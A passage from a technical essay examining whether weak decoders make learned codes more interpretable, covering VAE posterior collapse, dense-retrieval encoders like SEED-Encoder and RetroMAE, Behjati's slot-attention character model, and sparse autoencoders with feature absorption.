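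Word dropout limits the decoder's context without changing its depth. The decoder that collapsed had only one layer, so a shallow decoder can still bypass the code. Behjati's single-layer autoregressive decoder has the same risk.

When Bowman and colleagues trained on a collection of novels, the code held more information as they removed more words from the decoder's input, but the overall likelihood got somewhat worse. When they kept every word, decoding random codes gave stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. Removing a quarter of the words made the sentences more varied, and with all the words removed, the sentences were no longer plausible English.

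The more informative codes mostly captured the number of words in a sentence and their parts of speech, along with some of the topic. They did not sort sentences the way a reader might. "The pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile" could have similar codes because their syntax is similar, even though their sentiment is opposite.

### Codes that work only at the right points

One result from Bowman and colleagues comes closer to Behjati's claim. They trained a plain sentence autoencoder, without noise or a prior, encoded "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", and decoded points on the straight line between the two codes. The decoder returned the original sentences at the ends but produced strings like "horses are to buy any animal" in between. It was plainly using the code, but the code had no smooth arrangement that would let someone interpret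 a direction in it.

Bowman and colleagues traced this to the missing prior. With a VAE, the sentences along such a line were grammatical and usually changed a little at a time. They also trained the VAE with word dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. But they introduced the prior and the noise to organise the code, and word dropout to make the decoder use it. Behjati's argument depends on a stronger decoder leading to a worse-organised code, which they did not test. *A Hybrid Convolutional Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation* (2017) also cites Bowman and colleagues for the bypass, which it describes as the decoder ignoring the code and acting as a language model.

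A smooth code can also be harder to read. When Bowman and colleagues tested their codes with a linear classifier, they noted as a possible handicap that the Gaussian prior probably discourages linear separability. This means that a flat boundary may not divide the codes of, say, questions about people from those of questions about places.

Collapse can also be prevented without weakening the decoder. In *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) joined two large pretrained networks into a VAE. The encoder was BERT, which learns by predicting masked words, and the decoder was a 12-layer version of the language model GPT-2. They reset the KL weight to zero and raised it again over ten cycles. They also stopped rewarding reductions in a coordinate's KL term once it fell below a threshold. On the Penn Treebank, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 with the same decoder increased the estimated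 information in the code from 3.78 to 4.29, with almost no change in how well the model predicted the text.

### How the loss can be low without a good code

Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, made the case for weak decoders in dense retrieval. A dense retrieval system encodes each document in a collection as one vector, encodes a search query as another, and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. Everything the system can use about a document has to be in its vector. An autoencoder seems a natural way to train the encoder, since it has to squeeze a whole text into one vector $h$. Its loss for a text of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) is

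$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},h),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the decoder's prediction. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the next token given the same context and code. For each token,

$$-\log P_\theta=\log\frac{P}{P_\theta}-\log P.$$

Averaging over all texts turns the two parts into a divergence and a conditional entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\,\|\,P_\theta(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\big)+H(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\Big).$$

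The divergence measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible prediction. A deep transformer can make it small whatever $h$ contains, even if $h$ is random. The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. If $h$ is random, the entropy is $H(X_t\mid X_{<t})$, which tends to be low late in a long text because the earlier tokens help so much in predicting the next one. Both terms can therefore be low when the code contains little information, and Lu and colleagues conclude that a good reconstruction is not evidence of a good code.

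That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow that training will produce a bad code. An informative $h$ would lower the entropy terms by exactly the information it carries about the text. A plain autoencoder, unlike a VAE, has no penalty on this information, so an informative code still achieves the lowest possible loss. The derivation shows only that a strong decoder can achieve most of the reduction in loss without an informative code, so making the code informative reduces the loss only a little more.

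Limiting the decoder's context strengthens the incentive to put information in the code. Suppose a page mentions Mount Rainier ten times, at wide intervals. If the decoder's context includes all the preceding text, a code that identifies the mountain helps mainly at the first mention, because the name is in the context after that. If the context is only the previous two tokens, the name is missing at every mention, so the same information in the code lowers the loss all ten times.

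Lu and colleagues compared the decoder's internal vectors with the code at each position in the text. With full context, the similarity started high and soon dropped, but with a context of two tokens it stayed steady throughout. They suggest that a code trained with full context may describe the first few words and neglect the rest.

### The retrieval results

Lu and colleagues' model, SEED-Encoder, pairs a 12-layer encoder with a three-layer decoder that attends only to the previous two tokens. The encoder also trains on BERT's task of predicting masked words. After pre-training, they discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder on search queries with known relevant passages.

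They tested it on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing search queries and 8.8 million passages. The main score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10), averaged over queries. A query scores 1 if its first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, and zero below that. Recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results. BM25 is a classical method that matches words and doesn't use a neural network.

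| Model | Decoder in pre-training | MRR@10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 0.240 | 0.814 |
| Optimus | GPT-2, sees all preceding tokens | 0.244 | 0.880 |
| BERT, trained by Lu and colleagues | None | 0.320 | 0.933 |
| SEED-Encoder | Three layers, sees two tokens | 0.329 | 0.953 |

The comparison with BERT is the fairest of these because Lu and colleagues trained both models on the same text with the same settings. Adding the weak decoder raised MRR by 0.009, a small but statistically significant gain. With a fine-tuning method that picks harder wrong answers, the gain was 0.007 (0.339 against 0.332). On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained an answer for 80.4% of questions with the weak-decoder model, compared with 77.8% for BERT.

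The much larger gap between SEED-Encoder and Optimus is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the codes of random pairs of texts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Optimus's codes had a similarity of about 0.8 for texts of 256 or 512 tokens, while SEED-Encoder's averaged 0.48 at 512 tokens. Lu and colleagues attribute Optimus's high similarity to its strong decoder. But Li and colleagues had pre-trained Optimus on sentences of at most 64 tokens, while SEED-Encoder's training texts were up to 512 tokens long, so the high similarity may instead be due to the lack of long texts in Optimus's pre-training.

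High cosine similarity between codes doesn't prove that they are empty, either. The codes $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a similarity of exactly 0.8, yet the sign of the second number separates them. Such codes contain the information, but in an arrangement that a dot product captures poorly. Optimus's retrieval could be poor because its decoder bypasses the code, or because the decoder uses a code that is arranged this way. The retrieval test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

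Variations on SEED-Encoder give better evidence about the decoder. Lu and colleagues changed the decoder's number of layers and context window, kept the rest of the method the same, and repeated the MS MARCO test. Retrieval accuracy generally fell as the decoder's capacity rose, and a five-layer decoder with full context did worse than the weaker decoders. This supports weakening the decoder for retrieval, within a range of a few layers.

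### Removing the preceding words altogether

Two models from 2022 restricted the decoder's context further. One of them, *RetroMAE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), uses a decoder with a single transformer layer that fills in masked words instead of writing the text from left to right. The encoder receives the text with 15–30% of its tokens masked. The decoder receives the code and the text with 50–70% masked, so it has to rely heavily on the code. In a refined version, the decoder predicts every token from a separate random selection of the others, so the whole text provides a training signal.

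Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on MS MARCO and tested it on other collections without further training. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it scored 0.635 against SEED-Encoder's 0.541. On Quora, which tests finding duplicate questions, it scored slightly lower (0.847 against 0.852). The two models differ in masking and training signal as well as decoder depth, so these scores don't show that one layer is better than three. *RetroMAE v2* (2022) kept the one-layer decoder for the text's main vector and added a linear decoder that uses the individual tokens' vectors to recover which words the text contains.

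Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Contrastive Pre-training Approach to Learn Discriminative Autoencoder for Dense Retrieval* that even SEED-Encoder's decoder can bypass the code, since two preceding tokens are sometimes enough to predict the next. Their own decoder cannot bypass the code because it receives no tokens. It is a two-layer network that takes the code and outputs, for each word in the vocabulary, the probability that the word occurs somewhere in the text.

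The benefit was tiny. MRR on MS MARCO passages rose from 0.342 with SEED-Encoder to 0.344, and recall stayed at 0.963. A larger gain, to 0.355, came from adding a loss that favors similar word probabilities for two masked copies of one text and different probabilities for different texts. Ma and colleagues explain that words like "in" and "the" make up much of any text, so a code trained only for reconstruction partly encodes words that don't distinguish one document from another. If they are right, the information in the code mattered more by this stage than whether the decoder could bypass it.

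### What a retrieval score can show

A dot product can do very little to extract information from a code, so good retrieval requires codes that hold enough information in an accessible form. SEED-Encoder's codes seem to need less adjustment during fine-tuning than BERT's. With 10% of the MS MARCO training labels, SEED-Encoder reached an MRR of 0.318, almost the same as BERT with all of them. Its advantage disappeared on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with mostly short texts. On one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.843 and BERT scored 0.849. On the other three, their scores were within 0.002. A weak decoder therefore improved the code for comparing long texts when each is represented by a single vector, but didn't make the encoder better at language in general.

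But being accessible to a dot product is very different from being readable by a person. Suppose $q$ is the vector of a query and $d$ that of a document, each with 768 numbers, and rotate both by the same matrix $R$. Because $R^\top R$ is the identity,

$$(Rq)^\top(Rd)=q^\top R^\top R\,d=q^\top d.$$

The rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore every ranking and MRR. If some coordinate of the original code had stood for "about mountains", a rotation could spread that meaning over all 768 coordinates without affecting the score. The sum-and-difference code in the two-bit example was similar. A decoder like Ma and colleagues' doesn't rule this out, because it multiplies the code by a learned matrix, which can undo the rotation.

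Ma and colleagues displayed the probability that their decoder gave each word of a Wikipedia passage, and the informative words stood out from the common ones. A reader can learn from this what information the vector holds about the passage, but only because the decoder has converted the vector into word probabilities. GPT-2, which is a strong decoder, also makes the code in Optimus readable by writing out a sentence from it.

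## Which limit produces the units when slots are trained on text?

Behjati and Henderson chose a weak decoder for their character model, but the model also limits its code in several ways. Any of these limits could explain why its slots learn the units they do. Behjati's thesis contains the final version of the model and the fullest set of experiments on it.

The model was trained on Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 128 characters in English, German, French, Spanish, Czech and Finnish. Its encoder, a two-layer transformer, produces one vector per character. Slot attention then fills up to 64 slots of 128 numbers each, in a single round. Even the longest sentence fits at two characters per slot, so the number of slots doesn't force the model to form larger units. The pressure to do so could come from the penalty on open gates, the fixed noise in the slots' starting values or the one-layer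 decoder.

### From pairs of letters to "cook" and "ing"

During training, Behjati recorded which slots the decoder attended to as it produced each character. Her example is the sentence "the red colour associated with lobsters only appears after cooking." A slot typically covered two characters after 5 epochs (passes through the training data) and three after 50. After 125 epochs, one slot covered "cook" and another covered "ing".

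The penalty on open gates rose over the same period. For English, Behjati started it at 0.00002 and doubled it every ten epochs up to a maximum of 0.00064. She credits the increase with closing slots and making the remaining ones specialise. The penalty reaches its maximum at about epoch 50 on that schedule, so the last step, from three characters to "cook", came with further training at a constant penalty. The decoder had one layer throughout, so this limit can't by itself explain why the units grew, though it may have influenced what they grew into.

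Nothing in the model forces a slot to cover neighbouring characters. Behjati attributes the unbroken spans to the bottleneck. When slots are scarce, the most efficient code puts correlated characters into the same vector, and the strongest correlations in text are between neighbours. This explanation doesn't depend on how strong the decoder is.

Almost every slot also had a preferred place in the sentence when Behjati averaged the attention maps over all the test sentences. The same slot might therefore hold "cook" in one sentence and part of an unrelated word in the next, so we can't label it with a particular morpheme. Behjati and Henderson noted in an early version of their paper that the slots can still shift their boundaries to fit the sentence.

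### Predicting known units from the slots

Behjati and Henderson first compared the slots with two kinds of known unit. Byte-pair units come from an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. Morfessor's units come from a program that divides words into likely morphemes. For English byte-pair units, the probe's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.72 for the trained model and 0.17 for a model with random weights. The trained model's precision was 0.98 and its recall was 0.59, so most of the errors were units that the probe missed. For Morfessor's units, F1 was 0.76 with training and 0.23 without.

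The trained slots clearly contain much information about these units. But the probe has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, and such a network can recover both bits from the XOR code in the two-bit example. Its success therefore doesn't show that the slots encode the units simply. A linear probe would be a better test. The comparison with the untrained model shows only that the probe can't do as well with random features.

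The matching procedure also somewhat inflates the scores. At test time, as in training, the algorithm uses the correct answers to find the pairing of slots and units with the lowest loss. For example, a probe that predicted a full stop from every slot would get one pairing right in most sentences.

Behjati and Henderson used the same probe to compare three ways of initialising the slots, on Spanish text and byte-pair units. Giving each slot its own learned starting mean gave an F1 of 0.82. A shared mean plus an encoding of the slot's position gave 0.76, and the original method, in which all slots start from one shared distribution, gave 0.66. Information about position can account for 0.10 of the 0.16 difference between the best and worst methods. The decoder was the same in all three cases, so changing the initialisation alone changed the score considerably.

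However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting means, because the version with separate means also fixes the noise, while the other two learn how much noise to add. No reported run combines separate means with learned noise.

### An arbitrary code that a weak decoder can use

Behjati and Henderson's reason for fixing the noise casts doubt on how much the weak decoder contributes. They explain that text contains a finite number of short character strings, while a slot can take any continuous value. Without a fixed amount of noise, the model tends to assign strings to vectors arbitrarily, so the slots don't have to represent meaningful units.

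They give no scores for this failure, but they describe it as a problem for a model with a one-layer decoder. If it does occur there, a one-layer decoder can evidently read an arbitrary code. The weak decoder was supposed to exclude such codes, but the noise had to exclude them instead. The failure can't be total in every version, since the two Spanish models with learned noise still scored 0.66 and 0.76.

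### Keeping every sixth vector

For the final version of the work, Behjati added a baseline without slots, gates or noise. It keeps every $k$th vector from the encoder, discards the others, and reduces each kept vector to 128 numbers. The decoder stays the same. With a stride of $k=6$, "she played basketball" keeps the vectors at characters 1, 7, 13 and 19. If each vector stored the text up to the next one, the units would be "she pl", "ayed b", "asketb" and "all".

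In Behjati's attention maps, the stretches of text that the decoder read from each vector didn't correspond to meaningful units. They often had the same length, and they overlapped heavily at larger strides. The one-layer decoder could still rebuild the text, with an error of 0.0154 on the English test set. The slot model, set to keep about the same number of vectors, had an error of 0.0033, and its error was also lower in the other five languages.

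A decoder that guessed each character using only the preceding ones could not come close to either figure. Both models therefore use their codes heavily, so the bypass that Bowman and colleagues found with a single-layer decoder is not a problem here. The baseline also shows that a weak decoder and a small number of vectors are not enough to guarantee readable units. Slot attention, the noise or the gates must also contribute.

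Most of this difference disappears in the probe's scores. Behjati tested both models on byte-pair units and Morfessor units in six languages, and on human-annotated morphemes in English and French. The slots had the higher F1 in ten of these fourteen comparisons and the stride baseline in three, with one tie. The margins were usually small, although the slots did better on the annotated morphemes in both languages (0.78 against 0.74 in English, and 0.80 against 0.77 in French). Behjati takes this as a sign that slots are better at finding linguistically meaningful units. She ran each experiment only once, so it's hard to know how much of these gaps is due to chance.

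### Probing in both directions

A probe that predicts units from vectors has another weakness, which is clearest when the number of vectors changes. The table shows Behjati's results for English byte-pair units. "Forward" is the F1 for predicting the unit from the vector. "Reverse" is the loss for predicting the vector from the unit (lower is better).

| Characters per vector | Slots: forward | Slots: reverse | Fixed stride: forward | Fixed stride: reverse |
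|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.807 | −10.6 | 0.865 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 0.864 | −59.0 | 0.797 | −30.4 |
| 4 | 0.846 | −84.3 | 0.807 | −49.0 |
| 6 | 0.788 | −150.1 | 0.768 | −105.1 |

The baseline that keeps every second vector, regardless of the words, has the best forward score in the table. It has more vectors than there are units, so the matching algorithm has more chances to find one that predicts each unit. A designer who used only the forward score might therefore choose a code with no resemblance to word parts.

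The reverse probe is meant to catch this, because extra information in a vector makes it harder to predict from the unit. The probe takes a unit $u$, predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of the vector's 128 numbers, and pays the loss

$$\ell(m,u)=-\log\mathcal{N}\big(m;\ \mu(u),\ \sigma(u)^2\big)$$

for the actual vector $m$. The forward and reverse scores have to be good together. With two characters per vector, the baseline's high forward score comes with the worst reverse loss in the table. At every other setting shown, the slots do better than the baseline in both directions.

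However, the reverse loss depends on the size of the vectors as well as their content. If a model multiplied all its vectors by a constant $c$ and the probe adjusted its predictions to match, the loss would change by $128\log c$, although the vectors would carry exactly the same information. Halving the vectors would lower the loss by about 89. In the last row of the table, the slots' loss is 45 lower than the baseline's, and slot vectors about 30% smaller than the baseline's would be enough to produce that difference. This could happen in practice because a partly open gate shrinks its slot. Behjati's description of the probe doesn't mention rescaling the vectors to a common size, so differences in reverse loss between models are hard to interpret.

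The slots have the better reverse loss in nine of the fourteen comparisons at the target number of vectors, and they are better in both directions in six. The results are mixed even without allowing for scale. The decoder's depth cannot explain any of the differences, since every model has the same one-layer decoder.

### Classifying the titles of papers

Behjati also tested whether the learned units are useful for another task. She froze each model and trained a small classifier to assign the titles of scientific papers to one of twenty sub-areas of computer science, mathematics or physics. The average F1 on the test titles was 0.332 for a model with one vector per character, 0.408 for the baseline with a stride of six and 0.430 for the slots. The baseline, which keeps vectors at arbitrary places, thus achieved about three quarters of the slots' improvement over single characters.

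A model that received byte-pair units instead of characters scored only 0.337, although it also had fewer vectors than the character model. Behjati suggests that byte-pair units split rare technical words into meaningless pieces. Another possible reason is that the byte-pair model's encoder kept one vector for every unit it received, so it didn't have to compress anything. If so, having to compress the text during training helped, not just having fewer vectors. Slots also did better than the stride baseline when Behjati changed the number of vectors, since the baseline's score depended heavily on choosing the right stride.

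### A bottleneck inside the encoder

Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the slots with a bottleneck in a six-layer transformer encoder. In each of the last three layers, a module adds noise to the vectors and can drop a vector by setting its weight to zero. The training loss penalises the number of vectors and the information in them, and the penalty increases from layer to layer. Behjati and colleagues gave the decoder two layers for much the same reason as before, to stop it from compensating for a poor code.

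Behjati and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary transformer that had the same two-layer decoder but no bottleneck. In the last encoder layer, the bottleneck model kept only about 35% of its vectors, and its attention grouped characters into blocks that looked like words. To measure the resemblance, the researchers split each sentence wherever the most-attended vector changed, matched the resulting segments with the real words and counted the shared characters.

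| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 95.5 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| With the bottleneck | 85.2 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

The ordinary transformer's segments were usually one or two characters long and fell inside a single word, which gave high precision, but they covered little of the word. Since both models had the same weak decoder, the decoder alone did not produce word-like units. A weak decoder might still be necessary, because no model in the comparison had a strong one.

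The size of the units also depended on the strength of the penalty. As Behjati and colleagues increased the penalty, the characters merged into fewer vectors, until a single vector held the whole sentence. With a still stronger penalty, the code stopped carrying information about the input.

Behjati and colleagues matched the two models by validation loss, so they trained the ordinary transformer for 2,500 steps and the bottleneck model for 8,000. The extra training alone may have improved the code, which complicates the comparison. Tests of grammatical knowledge give some reason to suspect this. A probe for main-verb tense scored 83.4% on the bottleneck model's first layer and 73.1% on the ordinary transformer's, although neither layer contains a bottleneck. Pressure from the higher layers could also have changed the lower ones, so the cause remains uncertain.

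In a later chapter of her thesis, Behjati trained a model to group the tokens of image captions into phrases, using one loss for matching captions with images and another for reconstructing the caption. Without the reconstruction loss, each group's attention spread evenly over the caption and no phrases emerged. With only the reconstruction loss, the model still found meaningful groups, though they resembled the phrases slightly less than with both losses. Reconstruction was therefore important in that model, but the experiment didn't test how powerful the decoder should be.

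### Varying only the decoder

For the character model, Behjati tried encoders with four and six layers, which made no visible improvement. She also tried 16, 32 or 64 slots, several gate penalties and more rounds of slot attention, but she lists no other decoder depth. In her conclusions, she attributes the units to compression and adds that a reconstruction objective helps to divide the text into segments.

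An experiment to test the original argument would keep the encoder, noise and initialisation fixed and give the decoder one, two, four or eight layers. It would also need to hold the number of open slots constant, because the probe scores depend strongly on it. Behjati's objective with a target number of slots makes this possible, but the experimenter would need to check the final count, since the target only removes the pressure to close more gates. Each version would need several runs from different random starts.

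The probes should run in both directions, with all vectors brought to a common scale before the reverse probe. The forward test should use both a linear and a two-layer probe. If stronger decoders lead to entangled codes, the linear probe should get worse as decoder depth increases, while the two-layer probe might hardly change. If the noise and the gates produce the units, depth should make little difference to any of the scores. A deep decoder might also start to predict characters from the preceding ones and make little use of the slots. Both forward probes would then get worse, and swapping in the slots of a different sentence would damage the decoder's output less.

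Training time could affect this comparison too, because a deeper decoder may need more or less training than a shallow one to reach a given loss. Comparing the models both after equal training and at equal loss would avoid the problem in the bottleneck study.

A second test could check whether slots trained with a deep decoder are harder to use. The experimenter would freeze the slots and train a new one-layer decoder to rebuild the text from them, much as Singh and colleagues did with a mixture decoder and the slots from STEVE. If the new decoder did as well as a one-layer decoder trained together with its own slots, the deep decoder would not have made the code less simple in the sense the argument requires.

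These experiments would take fairly little compute. Behjati's model trained in five hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and the probes took about two days. Training five runs at each of four decoder depths would take roughly four days on the same card, or somewhat longer with the deeper decoders, and probing them would take about forty days. Probing is slow partly because the matching algorithm uses so much memory that Behjati had to process four sentences at a time.

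## Does a linear decoder make sparse autoencoder features meaningful?

The linear decoder in a sparse autoencoder is the weakest decoder in wide use. Researchers train these autoencoders on a language model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers outputs for each token. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron rarely responds to only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic.

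Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic suspect that superposition is one cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes few problems as long as only a few features are active at once.

### The code and its loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector of $n$ numbers. A sparse autoencoder with $m$ units computes

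$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i\,d_i .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $f_i$ is a latent, and the vector $d_i$ is its direction. If only latents 7 and 90 are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $b+2d_7+0.5d_{90}$. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

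The loss adds a charge for activity to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

Every decoder direction has length one. Otherwise, training could halve the sparsity penalty by halving all the activations and doubling the directions, without changing the code in any useful way. Some later autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents for each token, a rule known as TopK. The decoder has remained a linear sum, including in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

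### Why the decoder is linear and the encoder shallow

Behjati and Henderson kept their decoder weak because they expected simple codes to be more meaningful. Sparse autoencoders are instead based on the hypothesis that a network stores features as directions and that only a few are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that, if this is true, one may recover the features by looking for directions whose sparse linear combinations reconstruct every activation vector. A linear decoder matches the hypothesis because both treat activations as linear combinations of feature directions. This brings the design closer to identifiability theory than to the general argument for weak decoders.

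Linearity alone would do little to make the features meaningful. *Position* (2025) notes that if the encoder and decoder are both linear, principal component analysis, a classical method for finding the directions of greatest variation, minimises the reconstruction loss. Any invertible linear remixing of those components does equally well, as the sum-and-difference code did in the two-bit example, so the choice between remixings has to come from the sparsity requirement.

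The sparsity requirement in turn depends on a weak decoder. If the decoder could compute any function, the encoder could number all the activation vectors in the training data and represent each one with the same latent, at strength 0.001 for the first vector, 0.002 for the second and so on. The decoder would look up the vector from the number. Reconstruction would be perfect with one active latent and a very small sparsity penalty, but the code would be unreadable. With a linear decoder, a single latent can only produce points along one ray from $b$, so vectors in different directions from $b$ need different latents or combinations of them. The weakness of a sparse autoencoder's decoder therefore matters mainly because it prevents the model from meeting the sparsity requirement with this kind of code.

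The encoder is weak too, whereas Behjati and Henderson wanted a strong one. Finding the sparsest set of directions for a given vector is computationally hard, but powerful iterative methods can approximate the answer. Bricken and colleagues tried several, but worried that such methods might be "too strong", recovering features that the language model cannot access. An encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU resembles a layer of the model, so it should have about the same ability to pick features out of superposition. It also takes little compute to run on billions of vectors.

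*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means the next layer can read each feature with a linear probe. Features can be represented linearly without being linearly accessible if too many of them overlap for a linear probe to tell them apart. A linear decoder relies on the assumption of linear representation, while a shallow encoder relies on something close to linear accessibility.

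### Sparsity does not guarantee readable units

Before settling on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose own neurons were sparse. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, many neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present each time, all four are equally common, and each predicts a different next token.

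If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so the average cross-entropy is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

Squared error changes the result. If the four features are perpendicular vectors of length one, and a linear decoder with one latent reconstructs them, the best average error is 1/2 whether the latent fires for A alone or for A and B. The penalty on activity favours the latent for A alone, which needs a strength of about 1.15 a quarter of the time, for an average penalty of 0.29. The mixed latent needs a strength of 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. The decoder is linear in both cases, so the preference for the readable latent in this example comes from the squared error and the penalty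 together.

### The evidence that people can read the features

Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on a one-layer transformer. They excluded 460 latents that never or almost never fired. One researcher then scored a sample of latents and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident and specific his interpretation was, and whether it fit both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 units, including weak activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if one examines only its strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

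A larger test used Anthropic's language model Claude to write and test the explanations. Using the explanations, Claude predicted the activity of latents considerably better than that of neurons. It also used them to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effects of intervening on latents are more persuasive, because the autoencoder receives no information about how the language model uses its activations. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting this latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Fixing latents at a high value made the model generate text that matched their interpretations. We would not expect these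 effects if the latents merely reflected patterns in the data.

The code also accounts for much of what the layer does. Removing the layer's output raises the language model's loss. Replacing the output with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by only 21% as much, or 5.5% as much with an autoencoder that has 131,072 latents. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable.

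These are good reasons to prefer latents to neurons, but they aren't evidence that a linear decoder is better than another kind, because no experiment varied the decoder. The experiments also used a one-layer model, where, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the layer's effect on the output is approximately linear. This makes linear features more likely and the results less certain to generalise to deeper models.

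### How sparsity can hide a feature

Suppose a parent feature $p$ means "starts with S" and a child feature $c$ means "is the word *short*", so the child occurs only when the parent does. Suppose also that the network represents them by perpendicular unit vectors, also called $p$ and $c$. The activation vector is then $p$ for most words that start with S and $p+c$ for "short".

The readable code has one latent for each feature. In the alternative code, the second latent has the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, and the first is off whenever the second is on.

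| | Separate latents | Combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activities for an ordinary S-word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activities for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Charge for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore favors the combined latent. If the parent is present 25% of the time and the child 5%, the average penalty is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with the combined one. The TopK rule also favors the combined latent, because using it frees another latent to represent something else.

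The shallow encoder doesn't prevent this either. Its first latent can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-c\cdot x)$, which is 1 for $p$ and 0 for $p+c$, so the latent means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), because the specific latent absorbs the general feature.

They demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, at the frequencies used above, absorption appeared in the latents for those two features, and the other two latents stayed correct. The true features were linear and sparse in both runs, so the decoder had the right form even in the run where the code was wrong.

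If a parent feature and its child always occur together, every activation vector contains both or neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a feature with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for each of the model's layers, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per autoencoder. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and found the latent that best matched the probe. No autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did, so no single latent fully captured the information that a linear probe could extract.

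One latent in the third layer looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S-probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model.

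Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this contribution. They prompted the model for the word's first letter and measured how much it favoured S over other letters. Switching off the "short" latent had a far larger effect than switching off any other. It no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S-probe. The specific latent had absorbed the general feature, and the model used it there.

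To measure how often this happens, they counted words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They classed a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some trained on two other language models. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. It also covers only layers up to the 17th, because after that the model has copied the letter to another position in the text.

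Latents in very sparse autoencoders rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct words, while latents in less sparse autoencoders missed fewer words but fired on the wrong letter more often. A designer can look for a compromise, but Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting an autoencoder's size and sparsity is not enough to remove absorption.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar gap. Their Arabic latent didn't fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", but another latent specific to Arabic script did. They didn't test whether this second latent had absorbed the general feature, so the two may simply cover different parts of Arabic script. Chanin and colleagues also found harmless splits, such as one latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". A reader can combine those two into "starts with L", but can't guess which words the S-latent misses.

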